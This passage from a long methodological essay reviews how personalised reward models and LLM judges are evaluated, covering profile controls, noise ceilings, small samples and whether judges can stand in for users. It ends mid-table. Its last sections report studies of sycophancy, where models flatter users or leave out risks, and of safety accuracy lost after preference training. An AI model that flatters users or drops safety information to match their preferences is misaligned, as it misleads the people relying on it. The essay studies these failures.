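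For unseen users, the random swap still lowered the score by 7.9 points, but using a user's own history instead of a similar user's raised it by only 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a similar range of controls, from records matched on content to whole profiles swapped at random.

A closely matched control can also be too strict. If two patients have exactly the same tastes, swapping their profiles should make no difference to either of them. A small gap between a patient's score with her own profile and her score with the other patient's therefore shows that the model isn't using anything unique to her, but her profile may still be useful.

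The average-user control gives the most discouraging result. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. They fitted the model to 200 people, with a median of 225 pairs each, from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. The shared part was about three points more accurate than the original reward model. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. On both this dataset and PRISM, a user's own fitted preferences predicted her choices no better than a randomly chosen other user's preferences did.

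A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested theirs on data with known differences. On simulated users with strongly opposed tastes, a user's own preferences scored 40 points higher than another user's. When they gave two groups in the PRISM data opposite artificial preferences, personal accuracy was 88% and shared accuracy was 57%. So the method can find strong, simple differences, but it could still miss weak ones. On unseen PRISM users, Cai and colleagues found a gain of 0.7 points and Lee and colleagues found a gain of 1.4, so the personal part these methods can recover is probably small rather than zero.

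Controls can also reveal coding mistakes. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the published code of an earlier personalised method, it predicted about 98% of held-out choices. The code had stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%. A model trained without user information could also have used the brackets to identify the rejected response, so a no-profile control would have exposed the problem.

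A fair no-profile control requires training a second model with the same care as the first. Matched profiles take more work, because researchers need many users and must decide which similarities to match.

### A benchmark that a judge can do well on without the profile

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove general quality as a factor in the test. They took 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset where each question has a rubric of about five points that matter to the person asking. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to each question that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. The test is to pick the response that followed the rubric.

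Ma and colleagues ran 17 general reward models and LLM judges on these pairs without showing them the rubric or the user's profile. The highest accuracy in any of the three domains was 75.94%. They conclude that current models struggle with personalisation, but these models had no way to personalise, so the 75.94% is better understood as a no-profile baseline. Gemini 3 Flash reached 98 to 99% when it had the rubric, so a judge can demonstrate personalisation only in the range from about 75% to 99%.

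The baseline is high partly because the rejected responses are worse in general. Human annotators rated every response from 1 to 5, and the chosen responses scored higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness in all three domains. In the society and culture domain, for example, the chosen responses averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. The annotators rated these qualities alongside fit to the rubric, so a poor fit may have lowered a response's other ratings. But that can't explain how judges without the rubric got up to three quarters of the pairs right.

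Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal rubrics and common sense. In their example, the rubric for someone with a problem at work includes communicating with a supervisor. The chosen response suggests a structured conversation, while the rejected one turns to narrow technical matters. The explanation is convincing, but it means that a response that avoids a rubric often omits something any good answer would include.

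They also checked whether style alone could predict the correct answer. Simple classifiers that used only function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, got 61 to 65% right. Paraphrasing all the responses changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. Style therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may contribute. In arts and entertainment, the function-word classifier scored 65.0%, higher than nine of the 17 models, although it had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark. Neither check rules out general quality as an explanation, because a paraphrase keeps the content that made a response more or less helpful.

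Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the pairs, was the most accurate judge. It wrote both responses in each pair, so a preference for its own writing wouldn't raise its accuracy. But when told to avoid a rubric, it may have left out the same qualities it favours as a judge, making the pairs easier for it to judge. Pairs written by a different model would show how much this affected its accuracy.

The results with profiles are mixed. Adding the raw profile to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Having another model first predict the rubric from the user's history worked better, and often raised accuracy above the no-profile level. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model, each in two sizes, on other data. Adding a profile improved 12 of 15 results for the 8-billion-parameter versions but only 5 of 15 for the 3-billion-parameter versions. In every domain, the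 best score came from a model labelled "without profile", at 69.0, 71.2 and 71.0%. But according to the paper's appendix, this model still received some context about the user, so it isn't a clean control.

They then tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. Six reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and an LLM judge scored the picks against the rubric. The rank correlation between benchmark score and usefulness was 0.26, or 0.37 when the reward models guided reinforcement learning instead. Both correlations are higher than those for two older benchmarks, but with six models, a random ranking would reach 0.26 about a third of the time. The reward model with the highest benchmark score came first in both tests, but the one with the lowest score came second in both.

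A better benchmark would use pairs of responses on which people make opposite choices. If half the users prefer A and half prefer B, a judge that ignores the user can average at most 50%. Eldagla and colleagues came close to this with their simulated users. Applying a single set of preferences to everyone scored 52%, while applying each user's own preferences scored 91%. With real people, several must judge the same two responses, so they can no longer each ask their own questions.

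### The highest score anyone could get

Even a model that knew the patient's taste perfectly would miss some of her choices, because she won't always choose the same way twice. The highest accuracy any predictor could reach is the noise ceiling. Suppose she has a real preference on every pair and reports it correctly with probability $q$, with slips independent and equally likely in either direction. She repeats a choice if both reports are right or both are wrong, so the share she repeats is

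$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If she repeats 80% of her choices, $q = (1+\sqrt{0.6})/2$, or about 0.89. A perfect predictor always outputs her real preference, so it matches about 89% of her recorded choices.

The true ceiling may be lower, because the formula assumes that a slip is equally likely on every pair. Suppose instead that she is certain about 60% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. She still repeats 80% of her choices ($0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5$), but the best predictor is right only 80% of the time. If her certainty varies in some other way, the ceiling lies between 80% and 89%.

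*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) measured how often people repeat such choices. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. The last column shows what the results imply under the reasoning above.

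| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 59–71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 74–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 68–80% |

The study's own reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. That rate is the highest achievable accuracy only if people were either certain or guessing on each judgement. Otherwise, the model could still improve by up to 12 points.

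The sample is also small. The repeat rate for strong preferences has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, even before allowing for the pairs coming from only ten people. The difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. People may also look more consistent because they remember an earlier answer, or less consistent because they have changed their minds.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling by asking people to judge some pairs again after a delay. If people give the same answer about 70% of the time, measuring that rate to within five points takes more than 300 repeated pairs, and people could have judged new pairs instead.

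### Ratings with no preference behind them

The noise ceiling is based on the assumption that users who answer inconsistently have a real preference and sometimes misreport it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sometimes there is no preference to report. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Survey researchers call an answer given without a real preference a non-attitude.

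Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). In 44 of those 136, the prompt and response were exactly the same, and the researchers classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes. Because all 44 were selected for being inconsistent, the 57% can't be generalised to PRISM ratings as a whole. The researchers also treated generic content, such as a greeting, as giving nobody a reason for a stable preference, so their finding that inconsistent ratings of such content were all non-attitudes is partly true by definition.

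An inconsistent rating doesn't necessarily change a choice either. If the patient rates one explanation 90 on Monday and 70 on Friday, and rates the other 20 both times, she prefers the first on both days.

Evidence that inconsistent raters can lean in one direction is more worrying. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters may not be more trustworthy, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent. But if errors lean in one direction, averaging more ratings won't remove them, and the ceiling formula no longer applies.

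A personalised model can also score well by predicting something other than a preference. For example, a participant who usually clicks the left-hand answer is easy to predict if the model can see the order. Randomising the order and hiding it from the model prevents this. A "no preference" option and a few reworded or repeated questions help identify ratings that don't reflect a preference, but they leave fewer usable judgements from each person. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full checks are expensive and suggest repeating a small subset. They haven't tested whether removing the suspect ratings gives a better reward model.

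### Twenty judgements are very few

For the patient's 14 correct predictions out of 20, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.20$$

The model's true accuracy for her could plausibly be between 50% and 90%. She would have to judge about 320 pairs to reduce the margin of error to five points. In the PRISM test by Eldagla and colleagues, the median user had 15 held-out pairs.

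When each user judges only a few pairs, it is easy to find differences between users that don't exist. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of predicting any judgement correctly, for every one of 1,000 users, and each user judges 20 pairs. By chance alone, the model will get at most half the pairs right for about 48 users and at least 90% right for about 35. A researcher could then wrongly report that personalisation works well for some users and fails for others.

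Romanova and colleagues tested whether the benefit of using a person's own history instead of a random one was concentrated in a few users. The tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for 51% of the total difference, but with about five test questions per user, chance produces nearly the same concentration even when the effect is identical for everyone. On a scale where 0 means perfectly even, the observed concentration was 0.761, compared with 0.758 from chance. The effects did vary between users slightly more than chance predicts.

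The near-zero correlation between individual and overall model rankings in *Personalized Benchmarking* may have a similar explanation. A ranking based on one person's votes is very noisy, which would lower the correlation even if everyone had the same taste. Ranking the models twice for each user, from separate halves of their votes, would show how much of the ranking is stable. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) ran this kind of check on joke ratings. With a median of 70 ratings per person, the estimates of individual taste had a split-half reliability of only 0.26, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the halves.

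Pooling many users reduces the noise, but the way to pool them depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose one user judges 100 pairs and the model gets 80% right, while nine others judge 10 pairs each and it gets 60% right. Accuracy is 70.5% averaged over pairs but 62% averaged over users. The average over pairs estimates how often the model will be right if heavy users keep supplying most of the judgements, while the average over users is closer to what a typical person can expect. Ghafouri and colleagues found a large gap between pair-level and user-level figures in PRISM, where 20% of the similar pairs had inconsistent ratings but the median person was inconsistent on 56% of their own.

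A paper can report both averages from the same data. It should calculate its margins of error by resampling whole users, because 20 judgements from one person are less informative about the population than one judgement from each of 20 people. Detecting a small gain takes a lot of data. If a personalised model and a shared one disagree on 10% of pairs, estimating the difference between their scores with a margin of one percentage point takes about 3,800 pairs, and more if the pairs come from few people.

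### Leaving out the close calls

Researchers often drop pairs that a user rated almost equally, since these reveal little about what she wants. *PEARL* kept only the PRISM interactions that had four candidate responses and a difference of more than 0.3 between the highest and lowest ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. This left 5,011 of 27,151 interactions, or 18.5%, but because the paper applied both filters together, that figure doesn't show how many interactions were near-ties. The paper reports that its results also held with minimum differences of 0.1 and 0.2. The study of memory use tested its reward model on only the 291 strongest preferences out of 821 usable judgements.

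Filtering out close choices raises the score without improving the model. If a model is right on 90% of clear choices and 60% of close ones, and the two kinds are equally common, dropping the close ones raises its accuracy from 75% to 90%. The noise ceiling rises too, so comparing a filtered score with an unfiltered ceiling would make the model look better than it is.

The effect of filtering on the gain from personalisation is harder to predict. A large gap in ratings can mean that the patient feels strongly about bluntness, or that one explanation was plainly wrong and any reader would have marked it down. If most of the clear choices are due to plain errors, filtering removes many of the pairs on which knowing the patient's preferences would have helped.

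It is better to report accuracy separately for small, medium and large gaps, along with the share of judgements in each group and the shared model's score on the same pairs. This requires people to say how strongly they prefer a response, which takes longer than just choosing one. It also splits a small test set into smaller groups, so each accuracy figure has a wider margin of error.

### Old responses and new ones

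A reward model that ranks stored responses well may still be a poor guide for an assistant writing new ones. Stored responses often come from different models and differ in obvious ways, while the drafts an assistant chooses between may differ only in tone.

Reward-guided decoding adds a reward score to the language model's own score for each possible next token. A reward model trained on complete responses must then score incomplete ones. Rezk and colleagues measured whether the combined score still ranked the stored response the user preferred above the alternative. On TL;DR, one personalised reward model was 76.8% accurate by itself but only 50 to 55% accurate in combination, while the language models with no reward scored 62 to 65%. Another method's accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% to about 81%.

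They then tested newly generated text. Their dataset, Pref-LaMP, contains researchers' abstracts with the titles those researchers wrote, so a generated title can be compared with the real one. Methods whose accuracy on stored pairs differed by 20 points produced titles that were almost equally close to the real ones. Word overlap with a single title is a crude measure, since an author might have been happy with many others, but it did detect some differences. With a 7-billion-parameter model, putting relevant examples of the author's preferences in the prompt beat the best personalised reward model by about three points on a 100-point overlap scale.

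*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its personalised ranking model chose among 64 newly generated responses, and its choices overlapped more with the reference text than the choices of four general reward models did on all nine datasets. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 1 to 4.8 points on a similar scale. Some of that lead may come from learning what the task requires rather than what each user likes, so a fairer comparison would use a ranking model trained on the same data without user information. Accuracy on stored pairs can therefore carry over to new text, but researchers have to check this for each method of generation.

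The most direct check is to show the patient new explanations from the personalised and shared models, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which she prefers. Her answers apply only to the model versions she compared, so each change to the model requires another round of judgements. She may not want to keep reading explanations of her diagnosis.

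## Can anyone judge a personalised response in the user's place?

The patient can't read every draft that a developer wants to test, so someone or something else has to rate most of them. Another person or an LLM judge could read her profile and guess what she would like, or a reward model trained on many people's choices could score the drafts. The only way to find out how good these substitutes are is to compare their ratings with her own, which many studies don't have.

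Dong, Hu and Collier raised this problem in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024). In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), Zhang, Liu and August cite that paper among the reasons to doubt that language models can faithfully simulate users, and compare several LLM judges with people.

### Rating on behalf of a stranger

Zhang and colleagues used real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A model turned each user's conversations into short statements, such as "user prefers bullet-points", and three crowd workers decided which statements mattered for a new prompt. Five models then each answered the prompt twice, once generically and once using the statements that most of the workers had marked as relevant. For each statement, the workers rated their preference between the two answers from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer personalised).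 The same five models also rated the answers.

The workers rated 54.6% of the personalised responses the same as or worse than the generic ones. The average rating was 3.18, slightly on the personalised side of neutral. So personalisation helped little on average, but it didn't usually make responses worse.

| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 3.18 | – |
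| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |

Every LLM judge rated personalisation more favourably than the workers did. Llama had the highest correlation, although the paper's text says the proprietary models did best. Llama also inflated its ratings the most, which is compatible with a high rank correlation because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change their order. Llama was relatively good at telling which personalised answers were better than others, but a developer who used it to decide whether to personalise at all would greatly overestimate the benefit.

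A correlation of 0.376 sounds poor, but the workers' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. If we treat these as ordinary correlations, a fourth worker of the same kind would correlate with the average of the first three at about

$$\frac{\sqrt{3} \times 0.325}{\sqrt{1 + 2 \times 0.325}} = 0.44$$

The best LLM judges therefore come fairly close to matching another stranger. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the workers' ratings, and these reached about 0.3. The reward models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

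The study can't show how well any of these judges, including the workers, would match the users. The workers had never met the users and relied on statements that a model had inferred, some of them wrongly. For example, the model inferred from one translation request that a user "is learning French", and a judge who followed that profile closely would be judging for a different person.

LLM judges also mark more statements about the user as relevant to a prompt than people do. Each worker marked about 20% of the statements, while the models marked 40 to 60%. For a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, a small Qwen model marked the user's creativity as relevant. After reinforcement learning on the workers' decisions, its reasoning was that the answer was factual and should stay the same. Workers agreed with 61% of its selections after this training, up from 27%.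 Training a model to recognise when a fact about the user matters thus seems easier than training it to recognise a good personalised answer.

### Rewarding a mention

A response can mention a user's traits without being adapted to them. For example, it might begin "Given your interest in machine learning" and then give the same paragraph that everyone else would get. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 identify responses that explicitly mentioned a trait, then compared each judge's ratings of responses with and without a mention.

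Several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to responses that mentioned traits. The workers rated responses with and without mentions almost equally (a difference of 0.03 points), as did GPT-5.4 (−0.07). Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated responses with a mention 0.39 points lower. The models that mentioned traits most often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions most as judges (a rank correlation of 0.90, though across only five models). A developer who uses one model for both writing and judging could therefore reward that model's own habits.

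These differences are between separate groups of responses, which may also vary in other ways. A cleaner test would have the judge rate the same response with and without the phrase. The patient may dislike reading "since you have just had a diagnosis" at the top of every answer, even if a judge takes it as proof that the model remembered.

### Asking the users themselves

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with real users. They built a deep research tool that searches scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. The tool infers a user's profile from papers they select. It then proposes "actions" for tailoring the report, such as adding a section on metrics, and carries out the ones the user approves.

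They first tested it in the usual way, with synthetic users and an LLM judge. Given a synthetic user's profile, the judge preferred personalised actions to generic ones 91 to 95% of the time. But in an early trial with five real users, people liked each kind about equally often, roughly 60% of the time. The trial was tiny and used an earlier version of the tool. Still, the two results are compatible, because the judge was checking whether the actions matched a profile, and an action can match a user's profile perfectly without helping with their question.

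In the main study, 21 computer science researchers each spent 90 minutes with the tool and were satisfied with 73% of its output. Balepur and colleagues went through the rest and found nine common errors that their automatic metrics had missed. For example, profiles included statements about all of a person's work that were true of only a few papers. Actions were often too narrow, and reports too vague. Some less common complaints would be very hard for any outside judge to predict, such as that a profile statement was accurate but unimportant, or that the user didn't trust the tool to carry out an action.

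The researchers then tested whether LLM judges could have predicted these complaints. For each type of error, they matched every output a user had disliked with two the same user had liked, one chosen for its similar style. Four judges saw the same context as the user, plus a definition of the error and six examples. None did significantly better than always answering "liked", which would be right two thirds of the time.

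This result counts strongly against using a judge's verdict as it stands, but it doesn't prove that the judges learned nothing. Suppose there are 30 outputs and the user disliked 10. A judge that catches 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 20 is right 20 times out of 30, the same as always answering "liked". Yet it flags 80% of the disliked outputs and only 40% of the liked ones, which could help a developer decide what to show to real users. The tests were also small and could easily have missed a modest advantage. By the study's figures, users were dissatisfied in roughly 280 cases, spread over at least nine kinds of error.

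Few studies make this comparison. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 ACL conference and found that 17 used LLM judges, and 10 of those checked the judges' reliability. Only two of the 31 ran studies with real end users.

Real users have limits as judges too. They rated reports right after reading them, so they had to predict how useful the reports would be in their work. Some also misread the highlighting, which marked text that the tool had tailored to an action. When nothing was highlighted, they assumed that the content was missing, although the tool may have failed to mark it.

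### What a profile adds

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used real users' choices as the standard on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 800 pairs of responses from a widely used Chinese AI assistant. Some pairs came from users asking it to regenerate a response, and others from it offering two answers to choose from. The user's choice was known for every pair. The researchers sorted the pairs into four equal groups by what made the chosen response better: recognising the user's present state, inferring an unstated need, suiting the preferred style, or respecting a long-term preference.

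The profiles are coarse and cover age, region, schooling, life stage, the price of the user's phone, how heavily they use AI, and how often they give positive or negative feedback. Eighteen language models judged the pairs with and without these profiles. A reward model trained on users' choices also judged them, as did ten human annotators, who did not see the profiles. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each type of judge matched the user's choice. The figures for LLM judges are averages over all 18.

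| What made the chosen response better | LLM judges, no profile | LLM judges, profile | Reward model, no profile | Reward model, profile | People, no profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 69.4 | 68.7 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| Unstated need | 62.6 | 60.6 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Style | 53.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Long-term preference | 59.0 | 60.4 | 78.5 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| All pairs | 61.1 | 63.5 | 76.9 | 81.9 | 82.7 |

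The profile helped mainly with style, where all 19 automated evaluators improved, by 10.7 percentage points on average. Without it, the LLM judges were barely better than chance on the style pairs. On present state and unstated need, the profile made no difference to the reward model and slightly lowered the LLM judges' average. Hong and colleagues also let four of the judges reason for longer, but this was no substitute for the profile, and three of the four got worse.

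They suggest that a profile is most useful when the conversation doesn't reveal which response suits the user. But the human annotators matched the user's style preference 80.7% of the time without seeing the profiles. Most of the necessary information must therefore have been in the conversation or the responses, and the profile partly made up for something the models had overlooked. The study doesn't show how well people would have done with a profile, which would be the closest equivalent to a nurse who reads the patient's notes and picks an explanation for her.

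The trained reward model was much more accurate than the LLM judges. It was built on Hunyuan-3, which matched 64.8% of choices when prompted to judge and 76.9% after training, both without profiles. The trained model compared the two responses directly, and a version trained on the same data to score each response separately reached only 59.5%. However, the training data and the test came from the same assistant and partly from the same behaviour, regenerating a response. For training, the researchers assumed that users preferred the new response to the one it replaced. The advantage may be smaller on another assistant, or on preferences that people express in other ways.

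The researchers also checked whether the reward model was responding to the content of the profile. Replacing the profile with uninformative text changed the model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven parts of the profile changed it by 7.3 points, and by 17.4 points on style. But a stricter test of whether the model interpreted technical proficiency correctly found no significant effect. So the model clearly responds to profiles, but it may not interpret every part of them correctly.

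### An evaluator that knows the user

Hong and colleagues next used the reward model to judge new responses. Seven assistants answered 1,000 prompts with and without the user's profile. The reward model preferred the response written without the profile 62.5% of the time, but this fell to 54.8% when the reward model was also given the profile. At least by this measure, an evaluator that has no information about the user will therefore undervalue personalisation.

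When the researchers gave the evaluator a scrambled profile, 57% of the shift disappeared. So about 4.4 of the 7.7 points came from having the right profile, and the other 3.3 came from having any profile at all. The paper attributes the shift to the match between user and profile, but that match explains only a little more than half of it. The scrambled profile serves the same purpose here as the profile controls for reward models.

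Even with the right profile, the evaluator chose the ordinary response more often than not. Results varied widely between groups, with personalised responses winning 62.8% of comparisons for users who often gave both positive and negative feedback, but 38.1% for those who gave feedback only occasionally.

No user saw these responses, so the verdict is only as reliable as the reward model that scored them. Most assistants wrote shorter answers when they had a profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the lower the reward model rated the personalised versions (a correlation of 0.96). The shorter answers may have left out things that users wanted, or the reward model may favour length. If it does favour length, it would be a poor judge for the patient, who wants short explanations.

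### Judges that agree with one another

Vibe-testing means informally trying a model on your own tasks to see whether you like the results. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) automated it for coding. A language model rewrote standard programming problems as a particular kind of user might pose them, and LLM judges then compared two models' answers from that user's point of view. When the user was a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B on 3% of the original problems but 77% of the rewritten ones.

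To check the judges, six graduate students compared answers on behalf of a beginner or an advanced developer. This is how often different judges chose the same overall winner, or both called a tie:

| Judges compared | Original prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 94.4% | 40.0% |
| A person and an LLM | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Two LLMs | 90.9% | 100.0% |

The drop is large, but the personalised column covers only eight problems, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They had also kept only problems on which at least two of the three LLM judges agreed, which partly explains why the LLMs agreed so well. The students found the work exhausting. Personalised prompts produced longer answers, which some students skimmed, and the students found it hard to judge whether an answer met a request they didn't fully understand or share.

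The low agreement means that nobody has confirmed the LLM judges' verdicts on the kind of prompt that reversed the ranking, though it doesn't show that the verdicts were wrong. The results also depend on the choice of judges. When the researchers removed the votes of judges that were also competing, GPT-5.1's win rate on personalised prompts for the advanced developer fell from 58% to 40%. Only one judge, Qwen3-14B, remained in that comparison, so the drop could reflect its own bias or the removal of bias from the other judges.

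Agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence that they are right. Zhang and colleagues had people and models decide which facts about a user were relevant. The models agreed with one another more (an average kappa of 0.60) than the people did (0.43), and agreement between models and people was lowest (0.30). Models with similar training can share a mistaken idea of what a user wants, and adding more of them to a panel won't correct it.

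### A judge that agreed with people 90% of the time

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) reports a much more encouraging figure. Nine computer science graduate students made 419 judgements about pairs of responses, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of them on 90.14% of pairs (kappa 0.80). The study doesn't give the number of pairs, but the percentage would fit 128 out of 142, with about three judgements per pair. The margin of error would then be about five points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between this result and the others.

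The profiles came from people's posts on the social network Bluesky, while the questions came from participants in a different study. No real person had both the profile and the question, so no one could say which answer they would have preferred. The students and the judge were both guessing, from the same text, what an imaginary person would like.

The students had to pick the response that was "more personalized and useful". A stranger can often see which response uses more of a profile without knowing whether the person would find it useful. A judge with the same idea of visible personalisation would agree with the students. But visible personalisation can be bad. Li and colleagues found this in their own models, one of which answered a question about hazardous incidents by relating it to the user's interest in *Barbie*.

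The pairs may also have been easy to judge. The responses came from two small models before and after further training. That training had raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 5.59 to 7.27 on the judge's ten-point scale. If many of the pairs set an untrained model against a trained one, general quality could have decided them. The paper doesn't say how it selected the pairs or handled ties. In the vibe-testing study, the agreement of nearly 90% between people and LLMs was also measured on ordinary prompts, after the researchers had removed comparisons on which the LLM judges disagreed.

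Finally, a majority vote removes much of the disagreement between people. Suppose most people share one view, and each of three raters independently gives it on 80% of pairs. The majority will then give the shared view on 89.6% of pairs ($0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$), so a judge that always gives that view will agree with the majority equally often, even though two raters will agree with each other on only 68% ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, warns against reading such results as a sign that LLM judges outperform people.

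The disagreement that a majority vote removes may be what matters for personalisation. Suppose the patient sides with the majority on 60% of pairs. A judge that matches the majority 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to her tastes, would match her on only 58% ($0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4$). The 90% is good evidence that a judge can stand in for a group of graduate students answering this question. It doesn't conflict with the finding that judges fail to predict what a real user will dislike, because Li and colleagues didn't test that.

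### What to check a judge against

A judge that rates responses in the user's place has to be tested against the user's own choices. The user has to make those choices without knowing which response is personalised, and they have to be kept hidden from the judge. They should also cover the same kinds of response that the judge will rate later.

As with a personalised reward model, the test needs pairs on which users disagree, along with the judge's scores without a profile and with another user's profile. Giving another person the same profile and pairs is also useful. If a nurse matches a patient's choices 70% of the time and the judge matches them 68%, the profile may be limiting both. The patient's own consistency sets the noise ceiling, so she should see some pairs twice.

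A judge's stated certainty needs the same check. Itzhak and colleagues used it to settle cases in which a judge changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the two responses. Counting those cases as ties gave similar results, which suggests that using the certainty did no harm there, but not that the judge was right more often when it reported high certainty. If high-certainty verdicts are more often right, a developer could accept them and send the rest to users.

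How accurate the judge has to be depends on what the developer will do with its ratings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of how models behave, without any personalisation. The correlations for single responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and they were substantially higher when ratings were averaged for each model. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare two versions of an assistant across thousands of users but too unreliable to choose an answer for one patient. Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones, such as a consistent preference for long answers or for answers that mention the patient's diagnosis.

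Her choices are the right standard for whether an answer suits her, but not for whether it is true. She may prefer an explanation that flatters her or leaves out a risk, and a judge that predicts her choices perfectly will pick it too. Someone who knows the medicine has to check the medical facts separately.

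## What can a model lose while it follows a user's preferences?

A model can score well on the patient's held-out judgements while leaving out a treatment's risks. To detect such a loss, researchers have to measure something the preference score doesn't cover and compare the same model with and without the preference setting. Chang and colleagues did this for text qualities such as formality. Others have looked for reduced safety and accuracy, narrower advice, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for something else.

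### Safety after training on preferences

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods of predicting preferences on three datasets, mostly using reward models built on Llama-2-7B. It reports that the methods differed by up to 36% and that personalisation caused up to 20% "safety misalignment".

The 36% is a gap in pairwise accuracy on P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset whose simulated users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. These users disagree on nearly every pair, so a shared reward model scored 49%, no better than guessing. A model that received only a user's ID scored 50%. The best method, which learns from everyone but keeps a separate representation of each user, scored 86%, 36 points more than the ID-only model. On the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, where all five annotators agreed on about half of the items,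 the same method scored 68% and the shared model 64%. The choice of method can therefore make a 36-point difference when users disagree on nearly everything.

Average accuracy can also hide a loss for one person. In a version of PersonalLLM with eight simulated users, one user agreed with the majority only a third of the time. The method with the highest average accuracy (84%) predicted 57% of this user's choices. Separate models trained for each user averaged 81%, but this user's model predicted 71% of their choices.

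For the safety figure, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety well and trained it further on each preference dataset. They then tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. This is its accuracy on the safety pairs, in per cent:

| Reward model | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92 | 92 | 92 |
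| Shared by all users | 83 | 87 | 70 |
| Given the user's ID | 83 | 93 | 70 |
| Separate for each user | 88 | 93 | 82 |

The largest loss is 22 points, but personalisation didn't cause it, since the shared model lost as much as the one that received user IDs, and the separate models lost only 10. A more likely cause is further training on preferences that had little to do with safety. The contradictory choices in P-SOUPS may have made the loss worse for models that had to fit all users at once. Dong and colleagues didn't use these reward models to train an assistant, so we don't know how many unsafe answers this would have led to.

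### Needless details, missing options and agreement

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the output of 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, under four conditions: no information about the user, a user profile, passages from past conversations, and both the profile and the passages. The profiles covered ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences.

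They used three measures:

- **Irrelevant personalisation.** An LLM judge rated how free each response was of needless references to the user.
- **Useful-item recall.** For each of 100 advice questions, the researchers pooled the suggestions that models made to 50 different personas, which gave about 20 suggestions per question. They then had a language model mark which ones would be useful to each persona. If $A$ is this useful set and $C$ is the set of suggestions in a response, recall is $|C \cap A|/|A|$.
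- **Sycophancy.** An LLM judge compared each response with a general one and rated how far it had drifted towards the user's preferences.

All three scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. These are the averages over the 13 models:

| Measure | No context | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of irrelevant personalisation | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
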